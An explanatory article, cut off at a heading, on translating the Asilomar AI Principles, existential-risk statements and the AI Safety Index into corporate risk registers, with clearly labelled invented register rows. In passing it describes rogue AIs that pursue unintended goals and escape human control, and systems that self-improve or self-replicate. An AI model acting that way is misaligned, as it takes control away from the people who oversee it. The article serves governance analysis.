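# Turning society-level AI principles and existential-risk frameworks into corporate risk management

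## What a risk register records, and whose risk it counts

Enterprise risk management is the company-wide process of finding, scoring, treating and reporting risks. The company records these risks in a risk register, which gives each one a description, a score, an owner, the measures taken so far and the next review date. A software firm might list a data leak, a lawsuit and the loss of a key supplier. Managers use the register to decide where money and attention should go.

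Documents about what humanity should want from artificial intelligence look very different from a risk register. The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, for example, are a list of short statements about how AI research and its results should serve everyone. To act on such a document, a company has to enter the document's concerns in its register, each with a score and a person's name. This is difficult mainly because the people who write principles and the people who keep registers usually mean different things by "risk".

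### The steps of enterprise risk management

The most general guide to the process is ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), which offers guidelines for any organisation in any industry. It is published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. A third edition is at the committee-draft stage and will replace the 2018 text. Most industries follow much the same sequence of steps as ISO's, according to a 2005 review by Raz and Hillson cited in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025).

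A company begins by setting the context and criteria for managing risk. It decides which activities the process covers, what the company's objectives are, and what regulators, customers and partners expect of it. It also decides how it will measure risk and how much it will accept. If a risk is above this acceptance threshold, the company says it will not proceed without further measures. The threshold must be specific enough to check. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of email. Senior leaders might want email to work for the large majority of the day, and a threshold the company could check is that no interruption in core hours may last more than five minutes.

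Staff next identify risks by writing down what could happen, preferably as a short scenario running from cause to result. In one NIST example, construction work cuts an unprotected fibre-optic cable, so the company can no longer reach its financial systems. A heading such as "network problems" would leave staff with nothing to estimate in the next step.

That next step is analysis, in which staff estimate how likely the scenario is and what it would cost. Multiplying the two gives the exposure. Quinn and colleagues prefer numbers where a company has the data for them, and accept labels such as "low" and "high" where it does not. They also warn against stopping at the first loss. An outage costs money to repair, but customers may leave because of it, and contracts may carry penalties. (Estimating gets much harder for events that have never happened, a problem for later.)

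In evaluation, managers compare each result with the criteria from the first step and rank the entries. They then choose a treatment, of which there are four basic types. The sample register in the NIST guide shows three of them:

- The company *accepts* the theft of a PC from the reception area and spends nothing.
- It *transfers* part of the cost of a natural disaster to an insurer, for $125,000.
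- It *mitigates* a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock up its financial systems, by spending $3.7 million on divided networks and better backups.

The fourth type is to *avoid* the risk by giving up the activity, and then the lost business is part of the price.

Regular review keeps the register current. Risk owners, the named people responsible for each entry, check whether the measures work and whether the danger has changed. They rely partly on key risk indicators, which are measurements that show a risk is rising. One example is a jump in the number of outsiders scanning the company's network, which may come before an attack. Large organisations also merge their departments' registers into a single enterprise register and pick out the most serious entries for executives and the board. Executives and the board are unlikely to see information that the enterprise register has no column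 for.

### One row, filled in

The risk register row below, shown as a column, is for an AI developer worth $50 billion that stores its customers' conversations with its model. It uses the fields that Quinn and colleagues describe, plus a review date. The company and every name and figure in the row are invented.

| Field | What goes in it | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| ID | A reference number | 14 |
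| Priority | Rank among all entries | 3 |
| Description | The scenario, from cause to result | An attacker with a stolen staff password copies the conversations of 2 million customers and publishes them |
| Category | A heading for similar risks | Operational: information security |
| Likelihood | Chance of the event within a year, given present measures | 10% |
| Impact | Loss if the event happens | $400 million: $150 million in fines and settlements, $50 million in repairs, $200 million in lost contracts |
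| Exposure | Likelihood times impact | $40 million a year |
| Response type | Accept, transfer, mitigate or avoid | Mitigate |
| Response | The measures themselves | Hardware keys for every staff log-in; deletion of conversations after 30 days |
| Response cost | Price of the measures | $6 million a year |
| Residual risk | Exposure once the measures work | 4% × $300 million = $12 million a year |
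| Risk owner | The person who answers for the entry | Joan Pell, head of information security |
| Status | Where things stand | Open; 70% of staff have keys |
| Next review | Date | 1 March 2027 |

Suppose the developer's acceptance threshold for any single entry is $20 million a year (also an invented figure). The process works as it should here, because the company spends $6 million a year to reduce its exposure to the leak by $28 million, from $40 million to $12 million, which is below the threshold.

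But the impact field counts only the money the company would lose. The 2 million customers would lose something too, since some of them told the model about an illness, a debt or an affair. Their loss affects the score only to the extent that they sue, cancel their contracts or persuade a regulator to impose a fine.

### Two definitions of risk

The row follows from ISO's definition of risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". ISO defines a consequence as the outcome of an event that affects objectives. In a company's register the objectives are the company's, so an event that affects none of them has no consequence in this sense, however bad it is for somebody else. The effect may also be good. The sample enterprise register in the NIST guide lists a chance to hire a famous technologist one line above an attack on the workforce by fraudsters.

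Product safety standards use a different definition of risk, one that doesn't depend on anyone's objectives. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), for people who write safety standards for things like helmets and machinery. The guide defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The probability depends on who is exposed to the hazard, whether the dangerous event occurs, and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the damage.

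The two approaches also differ over who decides how much risk is acceptable. Under the NIST guide, a company's most senior leaders set its risk appetite, within legal limits. Under Guide 51, a tolerable risk is one people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society".

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard that Europe's standards bodies are preparing in support of the EU's AI Act, deals with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Its scope clause states that it "is not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". ISO 31000, by contrast, is intended for exactly that, and describes its purpose in the same words. The European text is not yet final, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German edition of the draft, was open for public comment until 11 November 2026.

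Society-level documents on AI use "risk" in the Guide 51 sense, while corporate registers mostly use the ISO 31000 sense, judging by the templates available to companies. Quinn and colleagues describe the common purpose of enterprise risk management as protecting an enterprise's mission, finances and reputation. Their model enterprise register has impact columns only for those three, even though their glossary defines cybersecurity risk to include harm to individuals, other organisations and the nation. *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, similarly argues that most risk management techniques evolved to protect a particular person or company, whereas some of the most important AI risks fall on society at large. Neither source surveys real registers, so the claim about what registers mostly record is a judgement based on templates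 and the discipline's habits.

I think the wording of the ISO definition allows it to cover harm to outsiders, because a company can choose any objective. A company that adopts "nobody dies because of our products" as an objective must then treat such deaths as consequences, and ISO already counts anyone whom a decision can affect as a stakeholder. Converting principles into register entries is therefore not hard, since it means adding an objective and a column. But the management that adopts an objective can later weaken it or trade it against revenue, whereas under Guide 51 harm counts whether or not management has made its prevention a goal.

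### The same event, entered twice

Company loss means what the company loses if a risk comes true, in money, reputation or legal position. Outside harm means harm to people other than the company's owners and staff, whether or not the company pays for it.

Suppose a criminal group uses the invented developer's model to write malicious software that cuts off a region's electricity for ten days, and that the chance of this is 1 in 200 a year. The figures here are also invented.

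| | Entry under ISO 31000, with commercial objectives only | Entry under Guide 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Misuse of the model leads to lawsuits and lost government contracts | Misuse of the model leads to deaths and damage during a long power cut |
| Severity | $3 billion company loss | 300 deaths and $10 billion of damage to property |
| Severity times probability | $15 million a year | 1.5 deaths and $50 million a year |
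| Test | The company's threshold of $20 million | What society will tolerate |

In the left-hand column, the power cut comes to $15 million, compared with $40 million for the data leak before treatment. This is below the threshold, so the company may accept the risk and do nothing more. In the right-hand column, the power cut causes deaths as well as property damage, and the property damage alone exceeds the leak's exposure.

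Treatments also differ in whose risk they reduce. If the developer buys insurance that would pay $2 billion of its costs, its exposure falls from $15 million to $5 million a year before the premium, but the same 300 people die. Training the model to refuse requests for malicious software could, if it worked, lower the figures in both columns. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses "mitigation" instead of ISO's broader "treatment" to exclude acceptance and transfer, such as insurance, which do not themselves reduce harm.

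The gap between the company's loss and the total harm widens as events get worse, because the owners of a company worth $50 billion cannot lose more than $50 billion of its value. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Measured only by the company's loss, such an event would come to $50 billion, the same as a bankruptcy caused by accounting fraud. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm short of extinction. Documents set different thresholds for it, so the term means little without a number. For example, 300 deaths could count as a catastrophe under one policy but fall well below the threshold in another.

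### Whose register, and which AI standards

What belongs in a risk register also depends on which company keeps it. A frontier developer builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. A deployer uses AI systems in its own work or products, whoever built them. A hospital that drafts patient letters with a purchased model is a deployer, and its register might cover wrong dosages in the letters or a day without the service. The risk that criminals use the same model to attack a power grid belongs in the register of the company that trained it. Some companies are both developers and deployers, and Ziosi and colleagues name Microsoft and Google as firms that produce AI systems and also provide them to others. They add that customers who retrain a model for a new purpose further blur the line between user and producer.

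Three general documents on managing AI risk come up repeatedly, and all three leave more room for harm outside the organisation than the model enterprise register does. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, and suggests that it first establish its role, for instance as producer, provider or customer. ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, adapts the ISO 31000 process to AI and lists stakeholders ranging from customers and suppliers to affected communities and society at large. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, from the same year, groups the work under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and has organisations trace a system's effects on individuals, communities and society.

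Ziosi and colleagues, an Oxford-led group that examined the risk management process stage by stage, find that most AI-specific standards predate frontier AI and were written for narrow systems, which do one job, such as reading X-rays. This causes difficulty at the first step, setting the context, because it requires a company to state what the system is for, and a general-purpose model has no single use. Its makers have to consider uses they never intended, but the group finds that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. They also find that the dimensions for assessing wider effects, such as well-being or fairness, are too loosely specified for companies to know which to apply.

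Campos and colleagues are more hopeful about the existing texts, and list ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 among the standards that frontier developers could draw on. The two views are compatible, because a developer can adopt the sequence of steps in these standards almost unchanged, but they give little guidance on which events to record, how to score them, or where to set the threshold.

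## How the Asilomar principles were drafted and what they say

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks, invited AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers to Asilomar, a conference ground on the Californian coast. The meeting produced 23 principles for the development of AI, nearly all one sentence long. Thousands of people have since signed the list, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. But the list is hard for a company to act on, in large part because of how the institute drafted it.

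### From a long list to 23 sentences

The organisers wanted to find out whether the AI community had a shared vision for the technology at all. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), they went about it in five steps:

1. They read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of views on how to manage it.
2. They boiled the list down to a set of principles by looking for overlaps and for points they could simplify.
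3. They surveyed the people who were coming to the conference, who suggested changes and additions, and then revised the draft heavily.
4. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the draft. They added several principles, improved others, and in several cases produced rival versions of the same one.
5. The organisers polled all the attendees on every version, and kept only principles that at least 90% of them supported.

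The groups discussed the drafts over lunch. *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a Slate Star Codex post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who took part, describes most of the drafts as "generic platitudes". Alexander's table, guided by a Harvard philosophy professor, agreed quite easily. Some people at other tables rolled their eyes at the project, and others reportedly "did everything short of come to blows". The computer scientist Bart Selman remembered a calmer lunch, and told Conn (2017), in *Bart Selman Interview*, that most of the principles sounded obviously good and only some needed changes.

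### What the 90% rule did to the wording

*Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists about 155 attendees. If all of them answered the final poll, any 16 could block a principle. A principle therefore needed wording that almost none of them objected to. The institute's account doesn't list the rejected wordings, so the main evidence of the rule's effect is the final text, the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017).

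The principles use very general verbs. People should "foster" a culture of trust, "share" prosperity, and "plan for" and "manage" advanced AI, but no principle specifies an amount, a date or a test. Nineteen of the 23 use "should" and only three use "must". Some also have an escape clause. For example, AI systems should be verifiably safe "where applicable and feasible".

Most of the principles also leave out who has to act. Only four have a grammatical subject who could act: "teams developing AI systems", "designers and builders", "humans" and "we". The principle on weapons reads, in full, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who signed the list, complained in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview* that this principle had no "operational form". A race needs at least two sides, and Weld expected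 each to blame the other.

In *Susan Schneider Interview*, Conn (2017) quotes the principle on responsibility as giving developers an "obligation and responsibility" to shape the moral consequences of their systems. The official wording is "a responsibility and opportunity", which is softer and easier to agree to. The version Conn quotes may well be left over from the drafting, though the institute doesn't explain the difference.

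The principles omit or leave undefined subjects likely to divide the attendees. They neither ban autonomous weapons nor call for a regulator. They also aren't ranked, which Weld found unsatisfying because some seemed much more important than others. The philosopher Patrick Lin, another attendee, told Gizmodo that people talked a lot about aligning AI with human values but little about what those values are. *A Critical Analysis of the Asilomar AI Principles* (Garbowski, 2017) similarly objects that the principles say little about what "beneficial" and "common good" mean. Schneider, a philosopher, wished the list had mentioned whether machines might be conscious.

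People could also support the same principle for incompatible reasons. The Capability Caution principle is that "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Weld agreed with it as a scientist but was bothered that it seemed to imply superhuman AI was an immediate danger. Weld was much more worried about job losses and terrorists using AI to kill people. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, took the principle as a reason to assume AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for that. Selman thought it meant only that nobody should rule superhuman AI in or out. All three signed, but they would presumably give a company quite different advice, so 90% support for a principle's wording is weak evidence that its supporters agree about what to do.

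Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, defended the vagueness. He told Gizmodo that he hoped people would interpret "beneficial intelligence" in many ways, and that the important thing was to get developers to think about the consequences of their tools at all. This is a reasonable aim for a first statement, but it leaves companies with most of the decisions still to make.

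### The 23 principles, and who could carry them out

The institute divides the principles into three groups but doesn't assign them to anyone. The last column below gives the smallest actor or group that could carry out each principle without waiting for others: one company in its own work, one state, or many actors together.

| Principle | In short | Who could carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| *Research issues* | | |
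| 1. Research Goal | Aim for beneficial intelligence, not undirected intelligence | Company |
| 2. Research Funding | Pair investment in AI with money for research on its beneficial use | Company |
| 3. Science-Policy Link | Keep up a healthy exchange between researchers and policymakers | Many |
| 4. Research Culture | Build cooperation, trust and transparency among developers | Many |
| 5. Race Avoidance | Cooperate so that teams don't cut corners on safety | Many |
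| *Ethics and values* | | |
| 6. Safety | Keep systems safe and secure for their whole working life | Company |
| 7. Failure Transparency | Make it possible to find out why a system caused harm | Company |
| 8. Judicial Transparency | Have AI in court decisions give explanations that a human authority can audit | State |
| 9. Responsibility | Accept a share of responsibility for how people use and misuse a system | Company |
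| 10. Value Alignment | Design highly autonomous systems so that their goals match human values | Company |
| 11. Human Values | Respect dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity | Company |
| 12. Personal Privacy | Give people the right to control the data they generate | State |
| 13. Liberty and Privacy | Don't unreasonably limit liberty by applying AI to personal data | Company |
| 14. Shared Benefit | Benefit as many people as possible | Company |
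| 15. Shared Prosperity | Spread the wealth from AI to all of humanity | State |
| 16. Human Control | Let humans choose whether and how to delegate decisions | Company |
| 17. Non-subversion | Don't use control of advanced AI to undermine civic processes | State |
| 18. AI Arms Race | Avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons | Many |
| *Longer-term issues* | | |
| 19. Capability Caution | Don't assume firm upper limits on what AI will be able to do | Company |
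| 20. Importance | Plan for advanced AI as a possible turning point for life on Earth | Many |
| 21. Risks | Match planning and mitigation to the expected impact of each risk | Company |
| 22. Recursive Self-Improvement | Put strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves | Company |
| 23. Common Good | Develop superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) only for everyone's benefit | Many |

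By this count, a company could carry out 13 of the principles and a state could carry out four, while the remaining six would need many actors working together. Several of the placements are arguable. For instance, a company can let its own customers see and delete their data, but giving people that right against every company requires a law. A state can tax AI profits and redistribute them at home, but sharing them with "all of humanity" would take many states. Non-subversion is on the state's list because a check on power shouldn't depend on those who hold the power, but the state may hold it too.

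The count of thirteen also overstates how much one company can achieve. A frontier developer could do its part under principle 22 by putting strict controls on its own self-improving systems, but the rest of the world would be just as exposed to a rival that had not done so.

### Five principles up close

**Race Avoidance** is one of the few principles that names who should act: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." A team can only do this if other teams cooperate too. According to Slate Star Codex, conference participants thought that if two teams were equally close to superintelligence and the first to arrive would gain a huge advantage, both would probably skip the safety tests. The attendees, mostly Americans and Europeans, realised they lacked similar contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers. Gizmodo also noted at the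 time that AI research had no formal safety standards to follow.

Under the **Human Control** principle, humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", but it doesn't specify which humans, who could be customers, engineers or regulators. If a company's managers let an AI system spend money without anybody's approval, humans have chosen to delegate, and the company has arguably complied. Lin didn't want meaningful human control over everything, and told Conn (2017), in *Patrick Lin Interview*, that it depends on the decision. Schneider doubted that people could safely delegate to a system much smarter than they are, because the usual ways of checking a program seem to fail for such a system.

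**Importance** is worded so that sceptics could sign it: advanced AI "could represent a profound change" for life on Earth, and people should manage it with "commensurate care and resources". The institute later made more ambitious use of it than of any other principle. In an open letter in March 2023, it quoted the sentence, argued that planning for AI had fallen far short of it, and called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. A vague principle can therefore serve as a premise for a specific demand if someone supplies the rest of the argument.

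The **Risks** principle comes closest to the language of a risk register. Under it, AI risks, especially catastrophic and existential ones, "must be subject to planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact resembles the exposure field in a register, but the principle sets no threshold for "catastrophic" and leaves open whose losses count.

Lin found the word "commensurate" ambiguous, because a response could be proportional to the probability, the damage or the product of the two. Lin gave the example of a catastrophe that affects everyone in the world and has a probability of 0.000001%. If it killed all 8 billion people, the expected toll would be 80 deaths. For the invented developer worth $50 billion, the expected company loss would be $500. Counting all future generations would make the expected toll far larger than 80, and Lin worried that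 such numbers could mislead people into overreacting to very remote risks.

Weld endorsed this principle too, but uneasily, because it seemed to assume a significant chance that AI would threaten human existence. Weld was more concerned about catastrophic risks, including those from quite simple systems. For example, software at the trading firm Knight Capital was far less intelligent than AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, but it lost the firm $440 million in 45 minutes.

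**Recursive Self-Improvement** is the strictest of the five in tone. Under it, systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". The word "designed" leaves room for dispute. If a developer's engineers use its current model to write much of the code for the next one, and then use the next one in the same way, the developer could maintain that it never designed any system to improve itself, even though the process as a whole does what the principle warns about. A company that accepted that the principle applied would still have to work out what counts as "strict".

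### Self-regulation by experts

The most developed criticism of the list concerns who attended the meeting. In *Getting democracy wrong* (Journal of Digital Social Research, 2024), Blue and Hogan compare the 2017 meeting with a famous one held at Asilomar in 1975. About 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, met there to discuss recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Scientists had voluntarily halted some of this research, and the meeting set out safety conditions for resuming it. The US National Institutes of Health turned the conditions into guidelines for the work it funded, and the scientists avoided stringent regulation.

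Blue and Hogan argue that this model lets a technology's developers define its problems and propose its rules, while the public merely receives them. They think the 2017 version was worse. The biologists of 1975 were publicly funded and discussed laboratory hazards that they understood, whereas many people at the AI conference had a financial stake in the technology. According to the conference records, Musk was a sponsor as well as a speaker, and the attendees included Larry Page of Google, Hassabis of DeepMind, and Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI. Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting, warned in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominate a field, it is too late for this kind of self-governance.

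The paper wrongly puts attendance at over 1,000 and names the AI critic Meredith Whittaker as absent, though she is on the institute's attendee list. But the five other critics it names are not on the list, and the wider public had no part in setting the agenda.

Blue and Hogan also argue that the principles promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority, and distract from harms that AI already causes. This criticism is harder to reconcile with the text, because only five principles fall under longer-term issues and others deal with courts, privacy and the distribution of wealth. It applies better to the conference, since Weld also thought the meeting had neglected nearer-term risks.

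Defenders of the list mostly point to its effect on the agenda. According to Slate Star Codex, one of the best-received talks, about "breaking the taboo" on AI safety research, described a postdoc who had hidden an interest in the subject from a professor who was hiding the same interest. Hearing prestigious people endorse the subject made it respectable. Lin valued the list for consolidating earlier proposals from groups such as Stanford University and the White House. Blue and Hogan object to whose agenda the list represented, but accept that it helped set the agenda for later frameworks.

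The defence is convincing as far as it goes, but an agenda doesn't bind anyone. Gizmodo observed that the list has no provision for enforcement or updating, and that a developer who violates it faces no consequences. The signatories the institute names are individuals, and a research director's signature doesn't commit the employer's budget. "Self-regulation" is therefore a rather generous term for the result. (The institute has since started grading companies on their safety practices, which puts more pressure on them than a signature does.)

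### California's resolutions

The principles' main official endorsement came on 30 August 2018, when California's legislature unanimously adopted a resolution supporting them, as the Future of Life Institute reported in *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018). The institute acknowledged that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations", but hoped the endorsement would create shared values between policymakers and researchers.

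A second resolution followed in 2023. It reprints all 23 principles and supports them as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy (AGORA, *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023*, 2023). Its only instruction is for the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies to the resolution's author. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, records the resolution as enacted on 30 November 2024, but the legislative session closed that day, so the date is poor evidence that both chambers passed it.

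The resolution cites 1,797 signatures from AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 from others, for a total of 5,720. The institute's page still shows that total, and the wording of the principles hasn't changed since 2017.

### The 2026 principles on nuclear and biological weapons

In April 2026 another group went to Asilomar to draft principles, this time on the narrower subject of how AI affects the risks from nuclear and biological weapons. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, which studies the spread of weapons of mass destruction, brought together more than 100 people from AI companies, US national laboratories, foreign ministries and universities.

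Principles were a small part of the conference programme. The agenda, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares* (2026), lists them for discussion in breakout groups "if time permits", after the main topics. They appear again in the closing session, alongside research priorities and governance proposals, and the agenda lists no vote. A few days later, the Center announced in *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026) that the secretariat would soon produce a statement of principles.

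The secretariat published seven principles ten weeks after the meeting, in Berke, Herzog and colleagues' *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (2026). The five authors write that they adopted the principles "on the basis of deliberations" among the participants. They cover human survival, control over nuclear weapons, nonproliferation, the duties of AI developers, monitoring and verification, international inclusion, and protection against disinformation and attacks on facilities.

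All seven headings contain "must", and the text beneath them is often more specific than anything in the 2017 list. On human control, for example, AI systems must not "initiate, authorize, or otherwise cause the use of nuclear weapons". People must be able to override AI outputs even under severe time pressure, and civilian and military authorities must be able to audit any AI system that supports nuclear decisions. States should deploy new surveillance and command systems only if someone has shown that they lower the risk of nuclear use. An official could check most of these requirements, whereas almost any human choice to delegate satisfies the 2017 principle.

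The drafting method probably explains part of the difference, because five authors don't have to find wording that 90% of a conference will accept. The narrower subject must explain some of it too, since it is easier to be exact about launching a missile than about human values. The newer text is still vague in places, such as where AI-enhanced monitoring must be "responsible and ethical".

The drawback of the secretariat's method is that nobody can tell how many participants agree with the result. Readers of the 2017 list know that at least nine in ten people at a named meeting supported each principle. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind spoke at the 2026 conference, but the agenda gave them no opportunity to vote on the text, and their presence isn't an endorsement by either company.

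This matters most for the fourth principle, under which frontier developers should assess emerging capabilities before release, recognise how these might lower the barriers to building or using weapons, and support stronger oversight as the risks increase. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, single out these companies because they usually notice a dangerous capability long before governments can respond. But developers need weapons experts to judge when a capability creates a concrete risk. The group wants a standing forum for developers and weapons experts because restraint has so far been ad hoc, as when Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026 over its ability to find and exploit software flaws.

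A developer could give each of those three tasks to a named person. The principle's last sentence goes much further. It would have companies' legal, financial and institutional obligations reflect "the overriding priority of preventing extinction risks". A company that took this literally would have to put preventing extinction ahead of profit. It is hard to imagine 90% of the people who met at Asilomar in 2017 agreeing to such a sentence.

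## Existential-risk frameworks from civil-society organisations

The Asilomar principles range from privacy to weapons, and only a few deal with catastrophe. Since 2023, civil-society organisations (non-profits outside government and industry) have published narrower documents about the worst outcomes. Some are short statements for well-known people to sign. Others analyse how a catastrophe could happen, or grade individual companies on their safety practices. A risk manager can take priorities from the statements, scenarios from the analyses and a checklist from the grades, though all need more work before they fit in a risk register.

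### Three statements for signature

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023 that called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. A short statement gives influential people fewer reasons to refuse to sign. The preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might open up discussion.

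The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among the signatories of the one-sentence statement. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement does not specify who should act or what they should do, so a chief executive could sign it without adding anything to the company's risk register. But the signature makes it awkward for the company's risk managers to leave out extinction as too far-fetched.

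The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, which are prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit under any circumstances, and to back them with robust enforcement. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley launched the call at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. The first signatories included more than 200 people and 70 organisations, according to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). More than 300 people and 90 organisations have now signed.

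In the discussion under their LessWrong post on the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), the organisers said they had hesitated over the word "extinction" and left it out because it would have kept most heads of state and organisations from signing. They wrote instead about the loss of meaningful human control, which they regard as a precursor to most of the worst cases and which early advisers found more concrete. Some of the team had expected to finish in ten days, and even the more realistic estimate of the organiser who reported this was "off by an order of magnitude".

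They also left the red lines out of the text. An FAQ on the website offers candidates, such as banning AI systems that copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, but the campaign endorses none of them. One critic objected that the central question is what the lines are. Segerie, who heads the French Center for AI Safety, replied that the exact wording is finicky and has to be worked out in a dedicated negotiation. Another commenter pointed out that AI laboratories already use AI to write code and evaluate models, and asked whether a company would comply if a human merely rubber-stamped an AI's decisions. The Asilomar principle on recursive self-improvement has the same problem.

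The call is addressed to governments, but its organisers ultimately want to change what companies do. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers pledged to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. Nothing stops a company from setting its threshold too high or not setting one at all, and a more careful company is then at a competitive disadvantage. The organisers want governments to replace these separate thresholds with shared ones.

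The Future of Life Institute launched its Superintelligence Statement a month later, on 22 October 2025, as reported in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed "safely and controllably" and strong public support for them to do so. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. In risk-register terms, the signatories want developers to *avoid* the risk by giving up the activity.

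The statement doesn't specify who would impose the prohibition or decide whether scientists had reached a consensus. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, called it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", which is milder than the word "prohibition" suggests. The signatories range from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and they probably don't all have the same policy in mind.

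*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports the main results of a US poll that the institute published alongside the statement. About 64% of respondents thought developers should not build superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summarised this as 95% of Americans not wanting "a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because the other 95% could include people who want fast development under rules and people who have no view on superintelligence.

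### Four sources of catastrophe

The Center for AI Safety has also published a much longer analysis, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside. Three researchers writing under their own names don't need anybody else's signature, so they can be specific. They sort the risks by cause into four categories, and for each they describe the hazards, tell illustrative stories and propose remedies:

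- *Malicious use*: people deliberately do harm with AI, for instance by engineering a pandemic.
- *AI race*: competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems or to hand over control to them.
- *Organisational risks*: accidents happen because the systems are complex and the people running them have a weak safety culture.
- *Rogue AIs*: systems pursue goals that nobody intended, and people lose control of them.

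Much of the paper's advice on organisational risks is addressed to AI developers, and a company could include most of it in next year's budget. The paper recommends that developers hire outsiders to attack their systems, release new models in stages, and prepare plans for responding to accidents. It also says they should show that a system is safe before deploying it, rather than wait for someone else to show that it is dangerous. It further recommends a chief risk officer and an internal audit team, both of which banks already have.

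The four categories work less well as headings in a register, because one event can belong under several. In the earlier invented example, criminals used the $50 billion developer's model to cut off a region's electricity, which is malicious use. If the developer had also shortened its safety tests to beat a rival to market, and an engineer who noticed the weakness had nobody to report it to, the race and the organisation would have contributed too. A risk manager would do better to use all four categories as prompts for each scenario than to file it under one.

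### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is an attempt to show whether particular companies are doing what they should, which neither the statements nor the analysis does. It covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral of France, and the Chinese firms Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. The institute chose them by their models' positions on a public leaderboard, their continued investment in frontier AI and their region. This is the fourth edition since November 2024.

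The Index has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (six indicators), current harms (nine), safety frameworks (four), existential safety (four), governance and accountability (four) and information sharing (ten). Some are nearly yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, while others require judgement, such as whether its strategy is credible. Risk managers will find the safety-framework indicators most familiar, because they cover risk identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance.

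The grading works as follows:

1. The institute's staff gather evidence from company documents, research papers, test results and the press. For this edition they stopped on 3 June 2026.
2. They send each company a survey about practices that it may not have made public. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered this time.
3. They arrange the evidence by indicator and company in grading sheets, with a short description of what each grade means.
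4. Seven outside reviewers, most of them professors, give each company a letter grade in the domains they know best. Each reviewer decides how much weight an indicator deserves within its domain.
5. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for A+ down to 0 for F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averages the six domains.

### The existential-safety indicators

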